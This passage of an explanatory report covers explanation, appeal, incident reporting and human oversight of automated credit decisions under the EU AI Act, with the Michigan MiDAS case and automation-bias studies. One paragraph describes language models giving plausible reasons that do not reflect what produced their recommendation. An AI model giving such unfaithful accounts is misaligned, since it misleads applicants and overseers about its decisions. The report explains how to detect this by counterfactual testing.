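A counterfactual that the lender has checked by running the system again avoids this mistake, because it is based on the system's actual output, but it can still be incomplete. On the original scorecard, the applicant would have reached 60 with another 10 points for income, so the lender could truthfully write that she would have got the loan with a higher income. She would then have no reason to look at the late payment. There are often several true counterfactuals, and the lender chooses which to give. For someone who may want to contest the decision,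 a good explanation should include any single record that would have changed the result if it had been different.

Counterfactuals can also mislead people who want to do better next time. If the applicant takes a better-paid job, her income might earn 50 points, but the points for her time in the job could fall from 30 to 5. With 20 points deducted for the late payment, her score would fall from 50 to 35 (50 + 5 − 20). *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) describes how research on this problem has moved from finding the nearest change that would reverse a decision to finding one that a person can actually make.

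An explanation can also be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't describe what produced the output. Some methods build a simpler model that imitates the complex one and explain the imitation. If the two models give different results for an applicant, she gets reasons for a decision that the real system didn't make. Dirutigliano and Baldini report that scholars who were once enthusiastic about explanations constructed after the fact now see them as potentially misleading. CK's case shows that the problem doesn't require advanced technology, since the account she received didn't match the assessment that counted against her.

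Language models make unfaithful explanations easy to produce and hard to notice. Suppose a lender asks a model to read each file and recommend a decision with reasons, and it writes that an applicant has not been in her job long enough. The model generates this sentence as text, just as it generates the recommendation, and nothing guarantees that the sentence describes what led to the recommendation. It may sound convincing simply because short employment is a common reason for refusing loans.

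The lender can test the stated reason by changing facts in the file and running the model again, several times if its answers vary. If the model still recommends a refusal when the applicant has been in her job for ten years, the stated reason was not decisive. It may still have contributed, as the late payment does in the table, where removing it alone changes little. It is a clearer warning if the recommendation changes with her postcode when her address wasn't among the stated reasons. Such tests can expose a false or incomplete explanation, but passing a few doesn't prove the explanation is complete.

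Lenders could avoid much of this by using scorecards for decisions they have to explain. Scorecards may predict less accurately, which would lead to more wrong refusals or more unpaid loans. Whether switching is worthwhile depends on how much accuracy the lender loses, which it can measure on past loans, but only for the people it approved. A lender that keeps the complex system still has to explain its decisions, so it should at least check the explanations against the system before sending them.

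### Contesting a decision without understanding the model

Applicants may not need an explanation to contest a refusal. A refused applicant knows her own finances, so she can send her payslips and bank statements, point out anything unusual and ask a person to decide again, without knowing how the system works. People have long contested bank managers' decisions without knowing how bank managers think. Dirutigliano and Baldini themselves see a difficulty in the common claim that nobody can contest a decision without an explanation, because it would seem to require explanations for every human decision too.

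They reply that the reasons for automated decisions are harder to guess. An applicant can guess that a bank manager cares about income and debts, but an AI system may rely on any correlation in its data. They cite a finding that dog owners tend to be less creditworthy. An applicant who has to guess may send payslips when the decision depended on something else. The CJEU took a similar view in CK's case, where it said that the right to contest a decision can't fully protect people who don't understand the reasons for it.

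Both sides are partly right, because understanding a decision is different from understanding a model. The scorecard applicant needs to know that the lender counted a late payment, which one it was and that she would have got the loan without it. With that, she can make an objection that a reviewer can check in a few minutes. She doesn't need to know how the lender arrived at 20 points for a late payment.

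This is not enough for some objections. Suppose the late payment was hers, but she thinks 20 points is too much for one payment that arrived a week late. Whether she is right depends on how often other borrowers with one late payment later repaid their loans. Neither she nor a reviewer can find that out from her file alone.

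## When an error requires action on the whole system

A reviewer can correct the decision in one file, but if the mistake came from something the system does to everyone, all the other files stay as they were.

The stranger's $6,000 debt could be on the applicant's record because a clerk at the credit agency once typed the wrong account number. That mistake affects only her and ends when the lender removes the debt. The debt could also be there because the scoring system matches debts to applicants by surname and year of birth, without checking the address. In that case, the system will keep assigning strangers' debts to many people with common names. Her file looks the same either way, so someone has to find out how the debt got there and whether other files have the same problem.

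### From the lender to the provider

*Article 26* of the EU AI Act requires a deployer to monitor a high-risk system according to the provider's instructions and pass relevant information back to the provider. If the deployer has reason to think, even without proof, that using the system as instructed may present a risk, it must suspend use and tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay.

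The Act takes the term "presenting a risk" from EU product law and applies it to health, safety and fundamental rights, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79* shows. In product law, the risk has to go beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose. Every scoring system refuses some people who would have repaid, so a few wrong refusals would not oblige the lender to switch its system off, but a matching rule that keeps adding strangers' debts to applicants' records might.

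If EU financial law regulates a bank's internal governance, the bank meets its duty to monitor the AI system by complying with those rules. This exception mentions only monitoring, so the bank probably still has to report a risk and suspend the system.

Under *Article 20*, a provider that has reason to think its system does not conform to the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and tell its distributors and deployers. If the system presents a risk, the provider must also investigate the causes, together with the deployer that reported it, and inform the authorities.

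A system can conform to the requirements and still produce wrong outcomes. The 800 wrong refusals could be consistent with the accuracy the provider declared, in which case Article 20 requires nothing. The provider would find it harder to defend the matching rule, because it makes the system less accurate than documented.

### Serious incidents

The Act also requires providers to report serious incidents. Under the definition that the European Commission (2025) quotes in its draft guidance, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

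A credit score is most likely to cause a breach of fundamental-rights obligations. For example, if the matching rule mostly harms an ethnic minority in which a few surnames are very common, the refusals could breach EU anti-discrimination law.

*Article 73* sets the deadlines, which run from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident:

| Incident | Latest report |
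|---|---|
| Most serious incidents, including breaches of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |

The provider must report earlier if it establishes that the system caused the incident or probably did. It can send an incomplete report first and finish it later. It must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action, but until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause. This could conflict with the duty to correct a faulty system immediately. A provider can usually meet both requirements by disabling the system and keeping a copy.

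A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If the deployer can't reach the provider, it takes over the provider's reporting duties. The draft guidance treats a provider as unreachable if it doesn't answer within 24 hours, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30*.

The guidance was due by 2 August 2025, but the Commission only opened a consultation on a draft that September. In *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, the law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026. The Commission does not appear to have published one by early December.

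The delay matters less because the July 2026 amendments, published in the Official Journal of the European Union, postponed Articles 20 and 26 to December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III. The amendments did not postpone Article 73, which has formally applied since August 2026. Like Article 86, however, it probably has no practical effect on those uses until December 2027.

### What 40 reversals say about 2,280 other people

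A deployer can report a fault only after noticing it, and appeals are an obvious place to look. In the earlier example, 120 of the lender's 2,400 refused applicants appealed, and a perfect reviewer reversed 40 refusals. A third of the appealed refusals were therefore wrong, but the share among all 2,400 could be different.

That was true in the example only because it assumed that people who appealed were no more likely to have been wrongly refused than anyone else. A real lender can't assume this, because it could see the same 40 reversals whether few or many of the other 2,280 refusals were wrong. If most people with good cases appealed, the share might be only 5%, or 114 people. If the people with the best cases were the least likely to appeal, perhaps because the refusal letter didn't mention the debt that caused the refusal, it could be half, or 1,140 people.

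To find out, the lender has to review a random sample of the 2,280 files as if the applicants had appealed. The sample must be random because officers who choose files themselves will tend to pick those that look odd or fall just below the threshold, and these may contain more mistakes than the rest.

Suppose the officers read 200 randomly chosen files, which takes about 33 hours at ten minutes each, and find a clear mistake in 30 of them, or 15%. Allowing for chance, the share among all 2,280 is probably between 10% and 20%, or roughly 230 to 450 people.

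A sample of this size can miss a rare fault. If the matching rule harmed only 23 of the 2,280, there would be about a 12% chance that none of them was in the sample. Officers reviewing the sample can also find only the mistakes they can see, so they miss most wrong predictions. The lender could detect some wrong predictions by granting loans to a few randomly chosen applicants below the threshold, but some of these applicants would end up with debts they can't pay.

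### Finding everyone the fault affected

A sample gives the lender an estimate of how many people a fault affected, but not their names. For that, it needs the cause.

The lender can start by recording the reason for every reversal. If 9 of the 40 reversals involved a stranger's debt, an engineer can check how those debts entered the files and find the rule that matched them to the applicants. The lender then searches for every refusal since the rule came into use where the address on the debt differs from the applicant's. Suppose it finds 310 applicants, and 140 of them pass the threshold when scored again without the debt.

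An officer still has to review the 140 cases, because some applicants have moved house and the debt is theirs. The other 170 would not get a loan anyway, but the lender may still hold wrong data about them. The search should include people who appealed and lost, since a reviewer who didn't know about the matching rule may have confirmed their refusals.

Action on the whole system depends on records. Article 26 requires deployers to keep a system's automatic logs for a period suited to its purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise. Banks keep these logs under financial law. Six months of logs would not be enough to trace a fault that went unnoticed for two years.

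Articles 20, 26 and 73 also don't expressly require anyone to reopen past decisions or tell the people affected. The lender could suspend the system and the provider could repair it without either of them telling the 140 applicants, who would have to request a review themselves.

### Michigan's unemployment fraud findings

Michigan had to trace a fault of this kind through tens of thousands of cases. From October 2013 to August 2015, its unemployment agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to identify benefit fraud and impose penalties. MiDAS made many of the fraud findings without any staff involvement.

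The agency produced a large share of the false findings by averaging wages. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the agency divided each total evenly among the weeks in the quarter. Suppose someone earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other eight. Averaging gives her $500 in every week, so she appears to have been hiding earnings while claiming benefits.

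People could protest, but this did not always protect them in time. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022) describes two cases. In December 2014 the agency told Grant Bauserman that he owed $19,910. He protested on time, but the agency took his tax refund in June 2015 and did not declare its findings void until September. Teddy Broe did not protest at first, because the notices went to an online account he had stopped using when his benefits ended. The agency rejected his appeal as too late, but later decided in his favour and returned the money.

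The agency eventually reviewed all the fraud findings from the period that nobody had appealed. It published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

| Original finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By the computer program alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By the program, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All cases | 62,784 | About 70% |

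Many people whose fraud findings were reversed had still received too much money. The agency said that in most reversed cases, people were not entitled to the benefits but had not intended to commit fraud. A reversal could also mean that evidence was missing. After the US Department of Labor disallowed the averaging, the agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied weekly wage figures, which employers were often slow to do.

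The figures suggest that investigators helped, but they don't show how much, because the agency did not refer cases to them at random. Investigators also left many false findings in place. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's interim report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), covered 14,454 cases with some staff involvement. The agency had reversed 6,872 of them, and 72% of those reversals involved averaged wages. Involving a person does little good if that person follows the same faulty rule as the program.

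Michigan also shows that partial figures can mislead. The widely quoted 93% error rate comes from an early batch of cases, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported before the agency had examined the rest. Appeals suggested a similar error rate. According to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), the state auditor found that only 8% of appeals upheld the fraud finding. The agency later upheld about 30% of the findings against people who hadn't appealed.

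The larger problem was that few people appealed. Appeals resolved 4,955 cases, about 7% of the total, while the review reversed about 44,000. Even if every appeal had succeeded, appeals alone would have left most of the false findings in place.

The correction took years and considerable outside pressure. The agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015, and Bauserman sued the next month. In 2016 it reviewed more than 20,000 cases handled only by computer. After the results came out, Sander Levin, a member of Congress from Michigan, called for a full review, and in 2017 the agency began reviewing the cases that staff had handled. That February it also settled a federal lawsuit with an agreement that made its reforms binding, as it announced in *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017).

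By the time the review ended in August 2017, the state had dropped criminal charges against 186 people, the Associated Press (2017) reported. The agency owed refunds of $20.8 million. In February 2019, it still hadn't reached about 500 of the people it owed, according to the State of Michigan's *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019). In 2022, the Michigan Supreme Court allowed Bauserman and Broe to seek damages beyond a refund for the way the agency had taken their money.

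### Faults the duties can miss

The AI Act might not have applied to a program like MiDAS, because averaging wages is a fixed rule that people wrote.

Where the Act does apply, its duties to report and correct begin only when someone has reason to suspect a fault, and outsiders can help find one. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines Avola, a rule-based tool that helps caseworkers in a Dutch city decide who qualifies for welfare. In workshops and interviews, eight people from the municipality, civil society organisations and ombudsmen's offices identified hazards that the city's public register entry alone did not reveal, including denied benefits and an inability to contest wrong decisions. These hazards were unconfirmed, but they gave the city specific failures to check for.

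Some faults may be too minor to report, but the boundary is unclear. DLA Piper (2025) notes broad industry criticism that the definition of a serious incident uses vague and undefined terms. Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, so one could argue that every wrong debt on a credit record is a serious incident if it breaches the GDPR. Authorities would then receive far more reports than they could read. On a narrower reading, they may never hear about a fault that gives thousands of applicants a slightly worse interest rate. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) also notes that the threshold is difficult to apply uniformly.

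The exemption for older systems also gives the provider a reason to patch a serious fault instead of redesigning the system, because a significant design change would end the exemption.

Finally, a deployer may see that something is wrong without being able to find out why. As Biewer, Baum and colleagues (2023) point out, people who use commercial software usually have no right to inspect how it works. They propose a monitor that needs only the system's inputs and outputs. It searches for pairs of similar applicants with very different scores, using the condition

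d_out(P(i), P(i′)) ≤ f(d_in(i, i′))

Here i and i′ are two applicants' data and P gives their scores. One d function measures how far apart the applicants' data are, the other measures how far apart their scores are, and f sets the largest acceptable difference in scores. If the lender allows a difference of up to 10 points between applicants who differ only in their postcode, scores of 610 and 560 would trigger a warning.

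The lender could send such a pair to the provider as evidence, but someone first has to decide which applicants count as similar, and the warning doesn't identify the cause. The monitor can also miss a fault that treats similar people equally badly. It might have missed Michigan's averaging, which would have made two claimants with nearly identical wages both look like frauds.

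## What the operator must understand about an output

A loan officer who sees a score of 540 can't tell whether something has gone wrong without knowing how the system normally behaves. The EU AI Act divides the job of supplying that knowledge between the provider and the deployer.

Article 14(4) of the EU AI Act lists five things that the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The provider must supply a system that makes these things possible and, under *Article 13* in the European Commission's edition of the Act, give the deployer clear and complete instructions for use. The deployer chooses the overseers, who need "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the Commission's text of Article 26(2). For the lender's system, these duties begin on 2 December 2027, the date that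 artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13* gives for uses listed in Annex III.

Article 26(2) doesn't specify the competence that each task takes, so the last column here applies it to the lender:

| The officer must be able to | The provider must supply | The lender must ensure |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it | Its purpose, tested accuracy and the known circumstances that affect accuracy | Training on the test results, and access to current figures |
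| (b) Stay aware of automation bias | Its oversight measures, though Article 13 doesn't mention bias | Training, and enough time to read the file |
| (c) Interpret the output correctly | Information on interpreting the output and, where applicable, on explaining it | Enough knowledge of lending to compare the score with the file |
| (d) Disregard, override or reverse the output | A description of the oversight measures that allow this | Authority to grant a loan despite a low score |
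| (e) Interrupt the system | A stop button or similar procedure | Authority to use it, and staff to handle waiting applications |

The July 2026 amendments did not change the wording of Article 26(2), as Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows, but they relaxed a more general duty in Article 4. All providers and deployers must now take measures to support AI literacy among the people who use their systems, including contractors, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *AI literacy*. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that they don't have to guarantee that each person reaches a sufficient level. A lender could meet the relaxed duty with a documented training course. Attending that course would not be enough by itself for the officers who oversee the lender's scoring system, because Article 26(2) requires them to have the necessary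 competence.

There is still little official guidance on how much competence an operator needs. The European Commission has promised separate guidelines on deployers' duties in its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). In the meantime, the *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from Spain's AI agency, AESIA, offers practical recommendations.

A provider also cannot give operators information it doesn't have. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with staff from a bank on questions for providers that build recruitment systems around another company's language model. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, they warn that such a provider may not get the technical information it needs from the model's developer, and that the employer using the system may then struggle to oversee it.

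### Right in 88% of cases, wrong in a third of refusals

The accuracy of the invented lender's system comes from four groups of applicants:

| | Would repay | Would not repay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 7,200 | 400 | 7,600 |
| Refused | 800 | 1,600 | 2,400 |
| Total | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |

The system correctly approves 7,200 people who would repay and correctly refuses 1,600 who would not, so 8,800 of its 10,000 results, or 88%, are correct. But 800 of its 2,400 refusals are wrong, or one in three, compared with 400 of its 7,600 approvals, or about one in nineteen.

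The overall figure is high mainly because most applicants would repay and the system approves most of them. A lender that approved everyone would be right in 80% of cases.

One in three refusals is wrong, but an officer who knows only the 88% figure will expect about one in eight to be wrong, and so will probably trust a refusal too much.

Article 13 requires the provider to state the level of accuracy, "including its metrics", but doesn't specify which metrics. A provider might give only the 88% figure. But its instructions must also help deployers interpret the output, which is hard without the error rate for refusals. The lender should ask for all four numbers and a description of the people the system was tested on. If the provider tested it only on people who had received loans, its figure for wrong refusals would be an estimate at best.

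The instructions must also cover the system's performance for specific groups, when appropriate. If 160 of the refusals went to self-employed people and 100 of those were wrong, an officer should be much more suspicious of a refusal given to a self-employed applicant than of the average refusal.

### Scores, confidence values and feature attributions

A score is an estimate based on people with similar data. If the system is well calibrated, about 70 of every 100 applicants given a 70% chance of repayment would repay. The score doesn't show whether a particular applicant is one of the 70. It also doesn't show that the lender should refuse the loan, because the lender chose the threshold for refusal.

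Scores can help an officer decide where to look for mistakes. Suppose 1,000 of the 2,400 refused applicants scored between 550 and 599, just below the threshold of 600, and half of them would have repaid. The other 1,400 scored lower, and 300 of them, about one in five, would have repaid. An officer whose screen shows only "refused" can't tell these groups apart and may spend as much time on the lower-scoring applicants as on the close cases.

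A confidence value is supposed to show how certain an output is, but providers calculate it in different ways. In some systems it is the score in another form, so a 30% chance of repayment appears as "will not repay, 70% confidence". An officer who treats this as additional evidence counts the same estimate twice. In other systems it reflects how closely the applicant resembles people in the training data. The instructions should make clear which meaning applies. High confidence doesn't mean the data are right. For example, the system could attach 95% confidence to a prediction of default based on a $6,000 debt that belongs to someone else.

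A system can also express uncertainty by giving a set of possible answers. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called conformal prediction, in which the set contains the correct answer with at least a chosen probability. The process can continue automatically if the set holds one answer, and a person chooses if it holds several. At the lender, officers would decide the cases in which the set contained both "will repay" and "will not repay". The probability holds on average across applicants, and only if new applicants resemble the ones used to set up the method.

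A feature attribution, which divides a score among the facts behind it, is mainly useful to an officer as a guide to what to check. If the unpaid debt accounts for most of the gap between the score and the threshold, the officer can compare the name and address on the debt with the applicant's. The attribution doesn't show whether the debt is hers or whether debts of that size predict default. It also doesn't show whether the result would be different without that fact, as with the applicant who had both a late payment and a job change.

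An officer could interpret all three correctly and still confirm a refusal based on a stranger's debt. Sterz and colleagues point out that Article 14(4) never mentions the system's input, although understanding it can matter as much as understanding the output. Elsewhere, the Act requires the provider's instructions to specify the input data when appropriate, and Article 26(4) requires a deployer that controls the input data to ensure that they are relevant and sufficiently representative. These rules help a little, but neither requires the officer who reads the score to look at the data behind it.

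### When the applicants change

A score can become unreliable even if nobody changes the system. Suppose a rival bank closes and its customers, mostly careful borrowers, apply to the lender instead. Of the next 10,000 applicants, 9,000 would repay, up from 8,000. The system still refuses 10% of the people who would repay (900) and 80% of those who would not (800). More than half of its 1,700 refusals are now wrong, even though its accuracy has risen from 88% to 89%.

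An officer who watched only the accuracy figure would think the system had improved. That figure also arrives late, because borrowers take months or years to repay or default. The lender can immediately see the share of applicants it refuses, which has fallen from 24% to 17%. This fall is the sort of unexpected performance that overseers should be able to detect under Article 14(4)(a), and it gives the lender a reason to review a sample of files, though it doesn't prove that more of the refusals are wrong.

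The link between people's data and their behaviour can change too. If a large local employer is about to close, its staff still have the same incomes and clean credit records, so the system gives them the same scores as last year. Of every 100 people with a score of 640, 85 used to repay, but perhaps only 65 will now. The refusal rate stays the same and nothing on the screen looks unusual. A loan officer who reads the local news may know about the problem long before it appears in the data.

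Article 13 requires the provider to describe known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect accuracy. The provider can't list every factory closure, but it can state which applicants and years its tests covered, so that officers know when an applicant differs from those tested.

### Bias, overrides and the stop button

Under Article 14(4)(b), officers have to stay aware that they may rely on the system too much, a tendency known as automation bias. Sterz and colleagues find this provision out of place among more technical ones, because automation bias is only one of many psychological effects that matter. Others include exhaustion and hindsight bias.

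Awareness of over-reliance is also hard to enforce. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* gives it as an example of something traditional compliance tests can't easily address. An officer could define automation bias correctly in an exam and still follow wrong scores at work. A concrete error rate may help more than a general warning. An officer who has confirmed 200 refusals in a row and knows that about 67 were probably wrong has a reason to slow down, even if few of the mistakes are visible in the files.

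*AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft European standard on human oversight from the German standards body DIN, has sections on awareness of automation bias and on testing for it. DIN published the draft in August and took comments until 7 October, so the final requirements may differ.

Under Article 14(4)(d), an officer can override the system by setting the score aside and deciding from the file, replacing the system's refusal with an approval, or reversing a refusal that has already taken effect. The officer needs a working way to do each of these. Adding a note to the file doesn't override a refusal if the refusal letter still goes out as scheduled.

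The stop procedure in Article 14(4)(e) must bring the system to a halt in a safe state. For the lender, a safe state probably means that unfinished applications wait in a queue. If the software instead refused them all when stopped, stopping it would do more harm than leaving it on. The officer also needs the lender's support, since somebody has to work through the queue, and an officer who expects to be blamed for a backlog may leave a faulty system running.

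### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues describe Article 14(4) as a loose collection of items without much structure. They start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk, and argue that an overseer is effective only if four conditions hold:

- causal power: the person can change the system or its effects
- epistemic access: the person knows enough to recognise a risk and to choose an action that reduces it
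- self-control: the person can decide on that action and carry it out
- fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk, while giving due weight to other people's interests.

Each condition can fail by itself. A loan officer whose stop button is disconnected has no causal power, however well informed they are. A loan officer who sees only "refer: 412" on the screen lacks epistemic access. Sterz and colleagues illustrate a lack of self-control with a person who oversees a fleet of driverless cars, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind would wander. Their example of bad intentions is a racist who oversees a university admissions system and deliberately overturns high rankings for people of colour.

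On this account, anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for reducing the risk. If the lender allows its officers 30 seconds a file and never tells them the error rate for refusals, the officers lack epistemic access, so they are not morally responsible for the wrong refusals they miss, even though their names are on the refusal letters.

Articles 14(4) and 26(2) cover causal power, epistemic access and self-control reasonably well, but say almost nothing about intentions. Sterz and colleagues attribute this to the law's focus on what people do, and an inspector could hardly measure an officer's intentions. The lender can still influence those intentions. An officer whose bonus depends on closing files quickly has a reason to confirm refusals, regardless of what the training course recommended.

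The four conditions set no minimum level of power or knowledge. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and think the necessary level depends on the context. Even loan officers who meet all four conditions could leave most of the 800 wrong refusals in place, because they cannot be trained to tell which applicants would have repaid.

### Knowledge as part of human involvement

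A deployer breaches a duty under the AI Act if it uses officers who don't understand the system's output. California's privacy regulations recognise human involvement in a decision only if the decision-maker knows how to interpret and use the output, reviews and analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has authority to make or change the decision.

An employer's software might give a job applicant a score of 72. A recruiter with full authority reads the score and the CV and rejects the applicant, but doesn't know whether 72 is a percentage, a position in the queue or a predicted performance rating. Under the state's definition, the employer has made the decision without human involvement, so it must comply with the rules on automated decisions. If the recruiter learns what the number means and uses it properly, those rules no longer apply. The definition gives employers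 a reason to train their staff, but a short course may be enough to exempt a business from offering an opt-out or an appeal.

English law may require public officials to find out how reliable an AI system is before they follow it. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, bases this argument on the duty to inquire, which requires an official to ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The duty comes from a 1976 case about schools in Tameside. A newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools, and the Secretary of State ordered it to carry out an earlier plan to replace them. He doubted that the council could select pupils in time, because teachers had threatened not to cooperate. Lord Diplock found that the Secretary of State had never established whether the council could manage without the teachers' cooperation.

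Huq argues that when AI materially influences a decision, the authority should inquire into the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. The extent of the inquiry would depend on the statute and on how heavily the authority relies on the system. This duty would fill a gap, because the safeguards for automated decisions in Article 22C of the UK GDPR don't apply once a person is meaningfully involved. The duty could also extend to input data. Browne Jacobson's *AI in local decision making* warns that a council may struggle to defend its decision if it can't explain where key inputs came from or how good they are.

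The courts apply the duty leniently. In a 2014 case about the reburial of Richard III, the High Court held that it is mainly up to the authority to decide what to ask. Judges intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had the information it needed. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this test is strict enough where AI contributes significantly to a decision, and suggests more searching review when fundamental rights are at risk. Huq thinks the test is adequate, because once an official relies heavily on a system, information about its reliability becomes central to a rational decision.

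The disagreement would matter to someone refused by a public loan scheme whose officials knew the 88% accuracy figure but had never asked about refusals. Under the lenient test, a judge might accept that a tested accuracy figure was enough. Under closer review, it would be easier to argue that the officials should have known that a third of refusals were wrong. The duty to inquire binds only public authorities, so it wouldn't help anyone refused by the private lender.

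### Does the operator need an explanation?

Officers can know how often a system is wrong without knowing why it gave a particular score. The AI Act allows for systems that can't explain their output. Providers have to describe a system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", and overseers work with whatever interpretation tools are available.

Some philosophers think proven accuracy is enough to justify trusting an output. Buijsman (2026) describes and disputes their arguments in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*. Durán and Jongsma hold that a doctor can be justified in trusting a chemotherapy dose because it comes from a reliable system. For them, good test results alone don't make a system reliable. A system that rated people's criminality from their faces would not qualify, because experts don't regard facial structure as a sign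 of crime.

London adds that doctors have often used effective treatments before anyone understood why they worked. If a hospital chooses a less accurate system because it is easier to explain, some patients' diseases will go undiagnosed. Krishnan argues that people can detect discrimination by comparing a system's results across groups, without an explanation of any single result.

Buijsman replies that even if only results matter, a system's accuracy is different from the accuracy of the decisions people make with it. In one experiment, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, then saw the answer of an AI system that was right 86% of the time and could change their minds. When they disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer 72% of the time. Their final answers were right in 53.9% of cases, no better than the 55.5% achieved by people without the system. In other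 experiments, people relied on AI systems too much.

An explanation could make up for lower accuracy, as an example with invented figures shows. The lender can choose between an opaque system that is right in 9,000 of 10,000 cases and an explainable one that is right in 8,800. Its officers reverse 500 results either way. With the opaque system, they can't tell which results are wrong, so 50 reversals correct mistakes and 450 overturn correct decisions, leaving 8,600 correct. If explanations help them choose better, so that 300 reversals correct mistakes and 200 overturn correct decisions, the explainable system leads to 8,900 correct decisions.

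Article 14 requires that overseers be able to override the system, even though the opaque system would produce the most correct decisions, 9,000, if the officers reversed none of them. A lender that discouraged overrides would also lose the corrections that depend on a person, such as removing a stranger's debt.

The other possible answer is that explanations don't help officers choose which decisions to reverse. If officers picked their 500 reversals no better than chance, the explainable system would end up with only 8,420 correct decisions. Buijsman acknowledges several studies in which feature attributions or counterfactuals made little or no difference to how well people used a system. Participants in such studies were also no better at predicting what the system would do. Buijsman concludes that these methods had failed to explain the system, so the studies show little about the value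 of a real explanation. That may be right, but it makes the claim that real explanations help hard to refute, because one could dismiss any unhelpful explanation as not a real one.

The better support comes from a few studies in which researchers designed explanations to make a particular output easier to check. In these studies, people relied less on wrong outputs and performed better overall. In an experiment by Spatola, people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that gave either bare answers or answers with explanations. Those who got bare answers relied on it more, even after its answers got worse.

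Buijsman also argues that explanations help people correct a system over time by making it easier to challenge its reasoning and find targeted fixes. Some faults are easy to diagnose without an explanation. When Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, people could guess the cause from the moon's shape and colour.

Buijsman does not reject opaque systems altogether. If one still produces better decisions even though it is hard to oversee, the argument from outcomes no longer counts against it. Buijsman prefers to keep the system's output separate from the final decision. One hospital system, for example, suggests which tests to run on a patient who may have sepsis, and doctors make the diagnosis from test results they understand. A health insurer pays claims automatically if its system scores them highly enough, and passes the rest to employees who decide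 without AI.

The lender could copy the insurer by approving 7,600 applicants automatically and giving its officers the other 2,400 files without scores. An officer could then explain a refusal in terms of the applicant's income and debts, but would still know that the system had not approved the applicant. The lender would also need someone who understood the system well enough to monitor the automatic approvals and notice if the wrong files were reaching the officers.

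## Whether human reviewers catch incorrect outputs

Giving loan officers files without scores makes sense only if seeing the system's answer can distort their judgement. Experiments with doctors, bankers and law students have tested whether this happens, and how often people notice that an AI system is wrong.

### Accepting wrong outputs and overriding right ones

A reviewer can fail by accepting an incorrect output (over-reliance) or rejecting a correct one (under-reliance). *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct from incorrect advice and act accordingly. Automation bias causes over-reliance, while under-reliance comes from algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine even when its advice is good.

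Suppose 800 of the lender's 2,400 refusals are mistakes, and two loan officers each review all the refusals and reverse 240. Both officers agree with the system 90% of the time, but only the first reduces the number of mistakes. The first officer chooses well, so 200 reversals correct a wrong refusal and 40 give a loan to someone who won't repay it, leaving 640 mistakes. The second officer chooses no better than chance, so 80 reversals correct a mistake and 160 create one, which raises the total from 800 to 880.

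Counting only the errors that a reviewer catches would also mislead. A loan officer who approved everyone would catch all 800 wrong refusals but lend to 1,600 people who won't repay. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) therefore argues that a test must measure both how often people catch errors and how often they leave correct output alone.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

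Doctors can follow wrong advice even after training in how to evaluate it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Half the doctors received error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

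Graders who didn't know which advice each doctor had received scored the first group's diagnostic reasoning at 84.9% on average and the second group's at 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of about 8 to 20. If the two groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the gap on the altered ones was about 28 points.

The trial had no group working without AI, so the gap combines two effects. Wrong advice may have misled some doctors, but their group also lacked the correct advice that the other group received, and only the first effect is automation bias. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong advice reduced accuracy below the baseline without AI.

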